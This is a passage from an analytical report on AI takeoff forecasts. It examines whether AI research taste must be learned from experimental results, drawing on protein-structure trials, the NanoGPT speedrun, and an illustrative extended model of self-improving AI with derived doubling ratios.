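Lifland's main reason for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts is that it leaves out AIs designing better chips, automating chip production and automating the rest of the economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. He also expects projects with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model probably make its predicted takeoff too fast, but he finds the reasons for expecting a faster takeoff stronger. Kokotajlo's reasoning is similar, although he trusts the model less about takeoff than about timelines.

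None of these reasons is a new argument that taste improves faster. This helps explain why Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years by 17 percentage points but the chance of one within a year by only four. Automating chip production can shorten a takeoff that would otherwise have taken a decade, but it can do much less within a few months.

In August 2026, Halstead added possible maximum and minimum lengths for takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for automated chip development, he gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that no one has thought to model. The minimum would matter most in simulations with a high taste slope, where the equations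 would otherwise let research move faster than the practical steps needed to turn a good idea into a better AI.

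## Does taste have to be earned through experience?

In the AI Futures Model, an AI's research taste rises with its effective compute. Oliver Sourbut thinks this treats taste as a generic competence and overlooks where it comes from. He raised the objection in comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's announcement of its December model, and has developed it in other writing on exploration.

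### Taste as a stock of lessons

Sourbut describes taste as a learned rule of thumb for estimating an experiment's value of information, meaning how much its result would help researchers decide what to do next. Suppose a team must choose between two designs for a large training run, has no idea which is better, and would waste $1 million by choosing the worse one. A small test that always identified the better design would be worth $500,000, because the team would otherwise choose wrongly half the time. A test that was right 75% of the time would be worth $250,000. If results from small models had no bearing on large ones, the test would be worthless.

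A researcher with good taste can tell whether a small test will predict the behaviour of large models. This is hard to work out from first principles, and much easier for someone who has seen many such predictions succeed or fail. Sourbut says such estimates can only come from observing experiments. The observation can be indirect, through textbooks, notes or conversations with experts, but somebody has to have run the experiments.

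On this account, taste accumulates at a rate set by throughput and sample efficiency. If an AI learns twice as much from each result but sees half as many results in the same time, it gains taste no faster than before.

Lessons from experience also become less useful as research moves into new areas, and Sourbut expects this to be most noticeable as models and datasets grow. A researcher might know from experience which changes improve a model with a billion parameters, then find that half of them do nothing for a model a thousand times as large. In sufficiently unfamiliar areas, the researcher has to return to trial and error. Faster progress makes old lessons go stale faster because it brings researchers to these areas sooner. If results arrive at a constant rate and a constant share of old lessons goes stale each year, taste eventually levels off.

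Researchers learn less from a thousand experiments run at once than from a thousand run one after another, because they can't use the result of one to design the next.

Sourbut accepts that part of the skill is general. Some people acquire taste faster than others, and habits such as planning carefully and looking for surprises are useful in any field. Experts sometimes contribute to other fields, but he thinks they almost always have to become familiar with the new field first. This observation is about people, who need years to read what an AI can read in days, so it may be weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could change fields.

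If reading a textbook counts as experience, it is hard to deny that taste comes from experience, and the AI Futures Model is compatible with that claim. The disagreement that matters for a takeoff is still whether the supply of results limits how fast taste can grow.

### Should more experiments improve taste faster?

Another reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* asked whether the model captures the effect of faster feedback on researchers' taste or makes taste depend only on effective compute. Coding agents already let researchers run many more experiments, which gives them faster feedback and should improve their taste more quickly.

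By September 2026, no one had posted an answer to the question. But the answer is in the model's equations, which don't include experience for either humans or AIs.

The effect the reader describes is probably real but limited. In the earlier example, the project had no more chips, so a hundred times as much coding labour only doubled the rate at which results arrived. Human researchers would also need time to study those results, and anyone who already had too many to read would learn little from more.

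A model that leaves out experience may therefore underestimate how fast taste improves while coding agents are increasing the number of experiments, and overestimate it once a chip shortage stops that number from growing.

### Can effective compute stand in for sample efficiency?

One defence of the model is that effective compute already accounts for learning from experience. If AIs with more effective compute learn more from each result, their taste can keep improving even when results arrive at the same rate.

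But effective compute and sample efficiency don't always increase together. An algorithm that reaches a given capability with half the computation and the same data doubles effective compute but leaves sample efficiency unchanged. Another algorithm might need only half the data but go over it twice as often, so that it uses as much computation as before. That would double sample efficiency without changing effective compute. Only the second algorithm would help an AI learn more from scarce experiments, but in the AI Futures Model, only the first would improve taste.

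Sourbut doesn't claim to know how closely sample efficiency and effective compute are related in practice. He notes that standard training methods have needed far more examples than people, and that this may be changing as models grow. He expects research on sample efficiency to have different returns from research on effective compute, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify. A developer can check a saving in computation by training a model and measuring the result. To check whether an AI acquires research taste faster, the developer would have to let it learn from a set of experiments and then see whether it chose better ones.

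### Can AIs inherit experience from records?

An AI can start with some experience. Sourbut thinks companies could add laboratory notes and interviews with their best researchers to its training data, which already includes reports of experiments. This might give the AI a lot of taste at once.

He sees limits to this. People usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it, which suggests that written accounts leave a lot out. Some of the most useful knowledge is proprietary, or exists only as intuitions that experts have never put into words. Published papers also mostly describe what worked, while an AI that chooses experiments needs to know what failed as well.

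His main objection is that old records increase the stock only once and don't increase the flow of new results. How long the head start lasts depends on how quickly taste goes out of date, which nobody has measured for AI research. A company could keep training its AIs on fresh logs, but those logs would come from its own experiments, so they would accumulate only as fast as it could run them.

### Can many copies pool what they learn?

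In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo considers it especially plausible that current AIs are limited by needing a lot of data and by not continuing to learn well after training. But he suggests that learning from the whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for the first limitation, and that regular model updates, large collections of files and new training environments might make up for the second. He doesn't present this as a theory of taste, and he is unsure how far AIs are from learning as efficiently as people.

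Pooling experience could make a big difference. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and each closely follows 20 experiments a year, for a total of 10,000. If an AI learns from all 10,000, every copy of it gains as much experience in a year as one researcher would in 500 years.

In a similar argument, a critic told Sourbut that AIs could get more data in less than a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. Sourbut replied that more data doesn't necessarily mean more relevant experience, which requires contact with frontier experiments, and that this might be the crux of their disagreement. The critic answered that human experts have seen relatively few frontier experiments themselves, so AIs could soon overtake them in relevant experience too.

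The critic has the better case on whether lack of experience will keep AIs below human level for long. All 10,000 experiments in the example could be at the frontier. But pooling experience doesn't increase the number of experiments. If the company keeps running 10,000 a year, the AI's stock of experience doubles in the second year, takes two more years to double again, and then another four. An AI can therefore overtake the best human quickly even though its experience grows by a smaller percentage each year.

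Most deployed agents also work on customers' problems rather than AI training experiments. Millions of coding tasks might teach an AI a lot about debugging without helping it predict which new training methods will work. How much they improve its research taste depends on how well lessons from one kind of work carry over to another. This is unknown, and it also determines how quickly taste goes out of date.

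### Can thinking longer replace experience?

A faster AI could spend far more time designing each experiment, but Sourbut tentatively expects sharply diminishing returns from extra thinking until new results come in.

A forum question, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, describes the intuition in terms of time. A plan made in one second might be weak, while five minutes might produce a reasonable plan and a day a better one. By the end of a year, further thought would add very little. Each period is about 300 times as long as the one before, so if returns were logarithmic, each step would improve the plan by about the same amount. If the step from a day to a year adds much less than the earlier steps, returns are worse than logarithmic.

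But the benefit of thinking longer depends heavily on how the value of ideas is distributed. Suppose an AI generates many proposals and can recognise the best one. If their values follow an exponential distribution, the best of 10 is worth 2.9 times the average, the best of 100 is worth 5.2 times and the best of 1,000 is worth 7.5 times. Each tenfold increase in the number of proposals adds about 2.3 times the average, so the value of the best one grows logarithmically. With the heavier-tailed Pareto distribution used earlier, the best proposals are worth 2.8, 8.9 and 28 times the average. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the value of the best proposal by more than three, so thinking longer helps much more than Sourbut expects.

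But these figures assume perfect judgement. The earlier comparison of imperfect judges showed that a long list helps an accurate judge much more than a poor one. Longer deliberation therefore helps most when an AI already has good taste. Deliberation can make up for some missing experience, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that only an experiment would expose.

### Nearly a million protein trials

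Few fields have recorded enough experiments, including failures, to measure how useful past results are. One exception is the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion programme in which American laboratories tried to determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* analyses the programme's records from 2000 to 2015, which cover 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins. About 98% of the trials failed.

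The laboratories entered their trials in a shared public database. From about 2005, they used machine learning to estimate each protein's chance of success from its properties and the record of past trials, so a failure with one protein could change the estimates for many similar ones. This is a narrow form of taste learned from experience, because the laboratories had limited capacity and had to choose which trial to run next.

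In an example from an earlier presentation of the work, a laboratory in New Jersey could choose on 30 May 2009 between a human protein involved in DNA repair, which had already failed eight times, and a bacterial protein it had never tried. By the machine-learning estimate, the human protein had a 6.9% chance of success on the next trial and the bacterial protein had a 0.12% chance. At those odds, success would take about 14 trials on average with the human protein and more than 800 with the bacterial one. Someone who knew only about the eight failures might well have given up on the better candidate.

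A coordinator at one laboratory told Zhuo that the growing record of trials had improved predictions more than the choice of algorithm had. That fits Sourbut's view that results are what matter. But the laboratories were choosing among fairly standard algorithms, so the coordinator's comparison doesn't show how much a far more sample-efficient learner could have learned from the same record.

Zhuo (2023), in *Exploit or Explore?*, simulated the laboratories without machine learning and found that they would have determined 7% fewer structures, with 9% fewer citations. Databases and data specialists received about 3% of total funding, which was probably worthwhile, but a 7% difference is small given so much accumulated experience.

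Giving up exploration would have been far worse. In a simulation where the laboratories never favoured a protein just because they had tried it less often, output fell by 51%. The laboratories missed many easy successes among proteins they had barely tested.

According to the later study, the laboratories chose proteins as if they added a bonus to each one's expected reward. The bonus shrank with the square root of the number of trials, so a protein's fourth trial got half the bonus of its first. The laboratories also favoured proteins they had worked on recently.

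A laboratory can follow such a rule without knowing much about proteins. The rule is closer to what Sourbut calls a general principle of exploration than to taste learned in a particular field. The simulations suggest that a capable newcomer with sensible habits could do quite well before gaining much experience, at least when trying something new takes few resources. This might be less true in AI research, where a project doesn't have the resources to test every idea once at full size.

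Zhuo also simulated laboratories that knew each protein's true chance of success in advance and always chose the trial with the highest expected reward. The "true" chances were estimates from a model trained on the complete record. The table gives the total reward compared with a simulation of each laboratory's usual approach. It leaves out the New York laboratory, whose records contained many unreliable dates.

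| Laboratory | Perfect information | Small random errors | Larger random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Illinois | 1.91 | 1.64 | 0.75 |
| New Jersey | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.68 |

The small errors are 30% of the random variation that Zhuo's model normally gives to a laboratory's choices, and the larger errors are 70%. Both matter less in California, probably because the estimated reward from each structure there is much larger relative to the errors.

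Perfect information would have roughly doubled what the laboratories achieved. In Illinois and New Jersey, a laboratory whose predictions had larger errors would have done worse by always trusting them than by following its usual approach. Someone who has learned a lot but relies on it too heavily can therefore make worse choices than someone who keeps trying unfamiliar options.

A doubling is small compared with the fiftyfold gains that the AI Futures Model allows beyond the human range, but the comparison is biased against the model. The laboratories chose from lists of proteins that the funding agency had approved, and the simulations kept those lists fixed, so the study measures only the value of choosing well from a list. In AI research, much of the benefit of great taste might come from ideas that nobody else would have proposed.

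### Learning curves and speedruns

Evidence from technology in general covers many more fields but is less directly related to research taste. According to a commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues compared two explanations of falling costs across 62 technologies. Under Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so experience drives progress. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law reportedly fitted only slightly better.

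The results are so close because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production is proportional to e^(gt) and cost is proportional to production raised to the power −w, then

cost ∝ (e^(gt))^(−w) = e^(−wgt)

This is an exponential fall over time, as in Moore's law. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where production speeds up or slows down. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with taste, because experimental results and effective compute have grown together so far.

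Another reader found that calendar time fitted semiconductor progress up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment did. This is a reason not to assume that accumulated effort always predicts progress better than time does, though it doesn't directly contradict Nagy and colleagues, because money invested and chips produced are different measures.

None of this separates taste from other sources of improvement. A factory that has made more chips may have better machines, more skilled workers or less waste, even if its engineers are no better at choosing experiments. Sourbut treats chips as an example of an industrial learning curve. He thinks a similar curve might describe the cost of running AI models, but considers how AI capabilities grow with scale a different kind of question.

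The NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, is closer to AI research. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, citing an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu, reports that training speed has risen as a power law in the number of attempts, but not in calendar time. The commenter repeated the analysis with 58 records and found much the same trend, apart from a jump in November 2024, when participants adopted a faster method for one part of the model. Training had become about 25 times as fast in under two years.

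If a single power law described all 58 records, each doubling of the number of records would make training about 1.7 times as fast. Each record would improve speed by less than the one before, from about 73% for the second to 1.4% for the fifty-eighth. Participants might have been getting better at choosing what to try even as improvements became harder to find, but the trend shows only the combined effect.

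The records also seem to leave out the attempts that didn't beat the previous best. To measure taste, an analyst would need to know how many ideas participants tried for each record and how promising those ideas were. If ten failures preceded each early record and only three preceded each recent one, participants' taste might have improved, or they might have started choosing safer ideas. The speedrun is therefore evidence that accumulated work predicts progress in AI training, but not that experience made the participants better at choosing experiments.

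### Training an AI on past results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* tests the link between results and judgement much more directly. The researchers trained a language model on the outcomes of earlier experiments and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The trained model predicted the winner of new comparisons better than general-purpose models without that training did, even when they had the same tool.

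This is evidence about taste, because the task was to predict which of two ideas would work. It supports Sourbut's claim that general capability isn't enough, since strong general-purpose models had been trained on plenty of papers and still did worse. Part of the benefit may have come from learning the format of the test, but the system's 63.6% accuracy on unpublished projects suggests that it also learned something about research.

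The same experiment also supports the idea that AIs can inherit experience, because the system acquired its judgement from other people's published results without running the experiments itself. A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cited the experiment, along with two studies of AI-generated research ideas, as a sign that models from around the end of 2024 already had roughly the research taste of a doctoral student at a top university, if not better. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because picking the better of two ideas is only one part of a student's work.

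The experiment also gives little evidence of how quickly taste would grow with more results. If doubling the number of past experiments raised accuracy by only one percentage point, a project with a fixed supply of chips would soon be improving its AIs' taste very slowly this way. But if a model ten times as capable could reach the same accuracy from a tenth as many results, the shortage of experiments would matter much less.

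## What happens to projected acceleration if taste comes from experience?

None of the forecasts described so far model an AI's taste as depending on the experimental results it has learned from. Two recent theoretical papers on AI that improves AI also have no term for this dependence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) works out when a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines when such a process could grow without limit in a finite time.

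Adding experience to the AI Futures Model takes two new equations. The extended model is an illustration made for this report, not a published forecast, and nobody has measured its two new numbers. It is meant to show which of the earlier conclusions would still hold if taste had to be learned from results.

### A model with an experience stock

Let an AI's taste (T) be a power of its experience stock (K):

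T = K^θ

The exponent θ sets how much experience improves taste. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use an arbitrary value of 0.5. At that value, an AI needs four times as much experience to double its taste.

The stock grows as results come in:

dK/dt = S^s × X

Here X is experiment throughput, S is software efficiency and S^s is sample efficiency. If s is zero, an AI learns the same amount from each result regardless of its software efficiency. If s is 0.5, a tenfold increase in software efficiency lets the AI learn about 3.2 times as much from each result. K therefore counts results weighted by how much the AI learned from them.

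Software improves by the same law as before:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

The diminishing-returns exponent β is again 0.315. AIs do all the research, and training compute is fixed.

In the AI Futures Model, better software raises research taste immediately, but if taste comes from experience, better software only makes AIs learn faster, and their taste improves once they have seen more results.

### Deriving the doubling ratio

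Keep throughput fixed as well, and suppose that in the long run software efficiency grows as a power of time, t^p, and experience as another power, t^q. The yearly increase in a quantity that grows as t^q is proportional to t^(q−1). Both sides of each equation have to grow at the same rate, so the experience equation requires

q − 1 = sp

and the software equation requires

p − 1 = (1 − β)p + θq

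Solving the two together gives

p = (1 + θ)/(β − θs)

q = (β + s)/(β − θs)

Taste grows as t^(θq), so it doubles whenever t rises by a factor of 2^(1/(θq)). Each doubling takes longer than the one before by the same factor. The doubling ratio is therefore

b = 2^((β − θs)/(θ(β + s)))

If θs is greater than β, p and q are negative. The same algebra works if t stands for the time left before growth becomes infinite, and it gives a b below 1. If θs equals β, software and experience both grow exponentially and b is exactly 1. With throughput fixed, uplift is proportional to taste, so b also applies to doublings of uplift.

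So better taste alone makes progress accelerate if θs is greater than β. In the AI Futures Model, this taste-only singularity occurs when the taste slope m is greater than β.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a general test, developed by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, that confirms the threshold. It applies to any system in which several stocks accumulate and feed one another. For each pair of stocks, the modeller works out how many per cent faster one accumulates when the other rises by 1%. The modeller arranges these numbers in a matrix and finds its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of all the feedback together. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. For software and experience, it is the larger solution of

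λ² − (1 − β)λ − θs = 0

This solution is above 1 exactly when θs is greater than β.

### What sample efficiency does to the ratio

The table compares the long-run doubling ratio with the one in the AI Futures Model for a taste slope equal to θs.

| θs | Learning per result after a tenfold improvement in software | b if taste comes from experience | b if taste rises with capability at once |
|---|---|---|---|
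| 0 | Unchanged | 4 | Taste never improves |
| 0.248 (the median taste slope) | 3.1 times as much | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 0.315 (the threshold) | 4.3 times as much | 1 | 1 |
| 0.63 (the slope *AI 2027* implies) | 18 times as much | 0.76 | 0.71 |

If sample efficiency never improves, growth in taste slows drastically. Suppose θ is 0.5, a company runs 10,000 experiments a year, and its AIs have learned from 10,000 so far. Their taste doubles when the total reaches 40,000, which takes three years. The next doubling takes 12 years and the one after that takes 48. Software keeps improving throughout, but that doesn't help the AIs learn faster. Each doubling takes 2^(1/θ) times as long as the one before, so it would take twice as long if θ were 1 and 16 times as long if θ were 0.25.

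At a θs of 0.248, progress still slows down, but less than in the AI Futures Model, even though learning from experience is an additional requirement. This is because experience accumulates. In the long run, K is proportional to sample efficiency multiplied by elapsed time, so taste keeps improving a little even when software hardly changes.

An accelerating takeoff reverses the effect. Most of the software improvement comes in a short period at the end, so the AIs have little time to collect results with their improved ability to learn. At a θs of 0.63, this raises b from 0.71 to 0.76. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 3.1 years instead of 2.8.

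The need to collect experience therefore dampens an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Sample efficiency matters much more, because it determines whether an explosion happens at all. With θ at 0.5, an explosion requires each tenfold improvement in software to let AIs learn at least 4.3 times as much from each result. That threshold would be about 2 times if θ were 1, and 18 times if θ were 0.25.

The choice of θ matters much less once θs is fixed. When θs is 0.248, the ratio b falls from 1.15 to 1.09 as θ rises from 0.25 to 1. When θs is 0.63, b rises from 0.73 to 0.79 over the same range.

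### The first doubling can be the hardest

These are long-run ratios, and a takeoff may not last long enough to reach them. Dividing the experience equation by the software equation shows how the stock approaches its long-run path:

dK/dS = S^(s+β−1)/K^θ

In the long run, taste is then proportional to software efficiency raised to the power θ(s + β)/(1 + θ). When θs is 0.248, the exponent is 0.27, so software efficiency has to increase about 13-fold for taste to double.

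An AI that starts with a large stock of experience begins with better taste but improves more slowly at first. Suppose a company's AIs have already learned as much as they would in ten years at their current rate, and software efficiency is tripling every year. Software efficiency then has to improve about 100-fold before taste first doubles. The second doubling takes a 15-fold improvement, and later ones take about 13-fold each. Filling an AI's training data with old laboratory notes could therefore let it match the best human sooner, but slow the growth of its taste for a while afterwards.

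### More chips

Throughput cancels out of the equation for dK/dS because more experiments speed up learning and software progress equally. Extra chips therefore get a project to each level of taste sooner, but they don't change how much its software has to improve to get there. In a model that leaves out experience, Burtsev similarly finds that higher research throughput speeds up progress but doesn't determine whether gains amplify themselves.

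But a growing supply of chips can keep taste improving even if sample efficiency never does. If throughput grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, experience eventually grows at the same rate, and taste grows by the square root of that, or about 1.6 times a year. Taste then doubles about every 1.5 years, instead of each doubling taking four times as long as the last.

That rate of growth is optimistic. In the AI Futures Model, a project with unlimited coding labour would need 4.1 times as many chips each year to complete 2.5 times as many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. A project whose supply grew at that rate would complete about 2.2 times as many experiments each year, and its AIs' taste would double every 1.8 years. If the supply stopped growing, each doubling would again take longer than the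 last.

Even a small improvement in sample efficiency makes a big difference. If throughput grows 2.5 times a year and s is 0.2, AIs learn about 1.6 times as much from each result after a tenfold improvement in software. In the long run, their taste doubles every seven and a half months, a steady pace that still depends on the chips. But as the project approaches that pace, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which an observer could easily mistake for a taste-only singularity.

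### The same past, a different takeoff

The AI Futures Model's taste slope is based on periods when people ran the research and the number of experiments was growing. If taste comes from experience, the slope could be lower once AIs choose the experiments.

If AI taste rose almost tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, as the median slope of 0.248 implies, then with θ at 0.5 the AIs' experience must have risen about 96-fold. If the number of experiments grew in line with the total supply of chips, at 3.3 times a year, it would have risen 18-fold over the 29 months between the two releases. Better sample efficiency has to account for the remaining factor of 5.4, while effective compute rose 10,000-fold, so s is only 0.18.

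In a takeoff with fixed chips, b would then be about 1.87. Each doubling would take almost twice as long as the one before, compared with about 20% longer in the AI Futures Model. Both predictions fit the same past improvement in taste.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, human researchers chose the experiments, so improvements in the AIs' taste didn't change how many experiments it took to improve the software. In a takeoff, the AIs choose the experiments, and those with better taste need fewer to make the same progress, so they have fewer results to learn from.

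This calculation is hypothetical, since nobody measured the research taste of either model. It also assumes that ten times as many chips allowed ten times as many experiments. With the diminishing returns to chips in the AI Futures Model, experiments would have increased only about 6.5-fold, so sample efficiency would have to explain more of the improvement, and b would be about 1.5.

### When old lessons go stale

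Some experience loses its value as research moves into new areas. To represent this, suppose that each 1% improvement in software makes δ% of the existing stock useless. The experience equation becomes

dK/dt = S^s × X − δ × (growth rate of S) × K

When software efficiency grows as t^p, its growth rate is p/t. The loss is therefore proportional to K/t, which grows as t^(q−1), as do the other terms in the equation. The values of p and q that solved the original equations still solve the equations with the loss included, so b is unchanged.

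The level of taste changes. Suppose δ is 0.3, so that a tenfold improvement in software halves the value of old lessons. If sample efficiency never improves, taste at any given level of software efficiency eventually ends up 26% lower than it would otherwise have been. It ends up 14% lower if θs is 0.248 and 8% lower if θs is 0.63. A project with worse taste makes slower progress, so a takeoff takes longer even though the doubling ratio is the same.

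The result would be different if lessons went stale at a constant yearly rate, for example because researchers left and nobody kept their notes. If progress were slowing, an AI's experience would then consist mostly of what it had learned in the last few years, so K would be proportional to current sample efficiency, and taste to S^(θs). The AI Futures Model uses this rule, with θs as the taste slope, and at a θs of 0.248 the ratio returns to 1.21. In an accelerating takeoff, new experience would soon arrive so fast that the yearly loss hardly mattered, and b would stay at 0.76 for a θs of 0.63.

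### Rereading and sharing results

In the equations, an AI learns from each result only once, with the sample efficiency it has at the time. But developers can train every new model on their whole archive of past results. If the archive is complete, a model that learns twice as much from each result gains twice as much experience from the archive, and its taste rises by 41% without any new experiments.

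Rereading doesn't change the threshold, but it removes the damping. During the last doublings of an accelerating takeoff, the archive hardly grows, so taste depends almost entirely on how well AIs can learn from it. At a θs of 0.63, b falls from 0.76 to 0.71, its value in the AI Futures Model. If sample efficiency doesn't improve, rereading adds nothing and b stays at 4.

So even if taste comes entirely from experience, a fast takeoff might not have to wait for many new results. That would depend on how much AIs could still learn from the incomplete records of past results.

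The equations also leave out results from other companies. If five similar companies shared all their results but developed their software separately, their AIs would have about 71% more taste at any given level of software efficiency. The doubling ratio wouldn't change, because each company would still learn in the same way, but from more experiments.

Burtsev shows that sharing can do more than this if one company's advances multiply the productivity of another. He uses a reproduction number, which compares the feedback from a gain in research ability with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and the other's advances add 0.4. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1 and could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone,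 which a forecaster who modelled only the leading company would miss.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

In the equations, results arrive continuously and AIs learn from them immediately. Real experiments take time, and adding chips can't shorten some of them much.

At a θs of 0.63, if the first doubling of taste takes a year, the sixth takes three months and the thirteenth less than two weeks. If the important experiments take three months, the equations predict that the sixth doubling will finish before the AIs see results from any experiment they started during it. From then on, the equations predict faster learning than is possible.

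Ord defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once. He proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum, no matter how much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger percentage improvement than the last.

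Different ways for AI to improve itself have very different generation times. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that redesigns the software tools around it, to months for a better way of training models and decades for a new chipmaking technology. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it quite plausible that progress will accelerate while the generation time falls, continue at a high but steady exponential rate once it can't fall further, and finally level off.

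Ord thinks even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge. If that is right, AIs can cut the time spent designing and analysing experiments almost to nothing, but research will still take at least as long as the experiments take to run.

Burtsev derives a similar limit from the time it takes to develop a successor model. With a reproduction number of 2 and very high throughput, a small lead in research ability can at best double once per development cycle. If a cycle takes three months, the lead can't double faster than every three months, even with more chips.

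### Misleading results and other assumptions

The model counts every result as a gain in experience, but some results are misleading, as when a change helps small models but harms large ones. If a constant share of results is useless, taste is lower but the doubling ratio stays the same. If the useful share falls as software improves, this has the same effect as a lower s. At a θs of 0.63, the acceleration would stop if the useful share fell by about three quarters with each tenfold improvement in software.

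If an AI chooses its own experiments and wrongly dismisses a line of research, it will run few experiments there and may never find out that it was wrong. Its experience would keep growing while its taste stayed the same or got worse. A formula that calculates taste only from the amount of experience can't represent this.

The formula also assumes that taste rises as a power of experience. If taste rose with the logarithm of experience instead, each tenfold increase in experience would add a fixed amount of taste rather than multiply it. Diminishing returns in software would then eventually stop progress from accelerating for any value of s, however fast sample efficiency improved. If discoveries didn't get harder at all, software efficiency would grow at a rate roughly proportional to S × log(S), which Ord uses as an example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

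Extra parameters also make it easier to change a forecast by changing its assumptions. METR notes that a single parameter for how time horizons grow could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The experience model adds two exponents for which there are no estimates, and changing only one of them moves b from 4 to 0.76.
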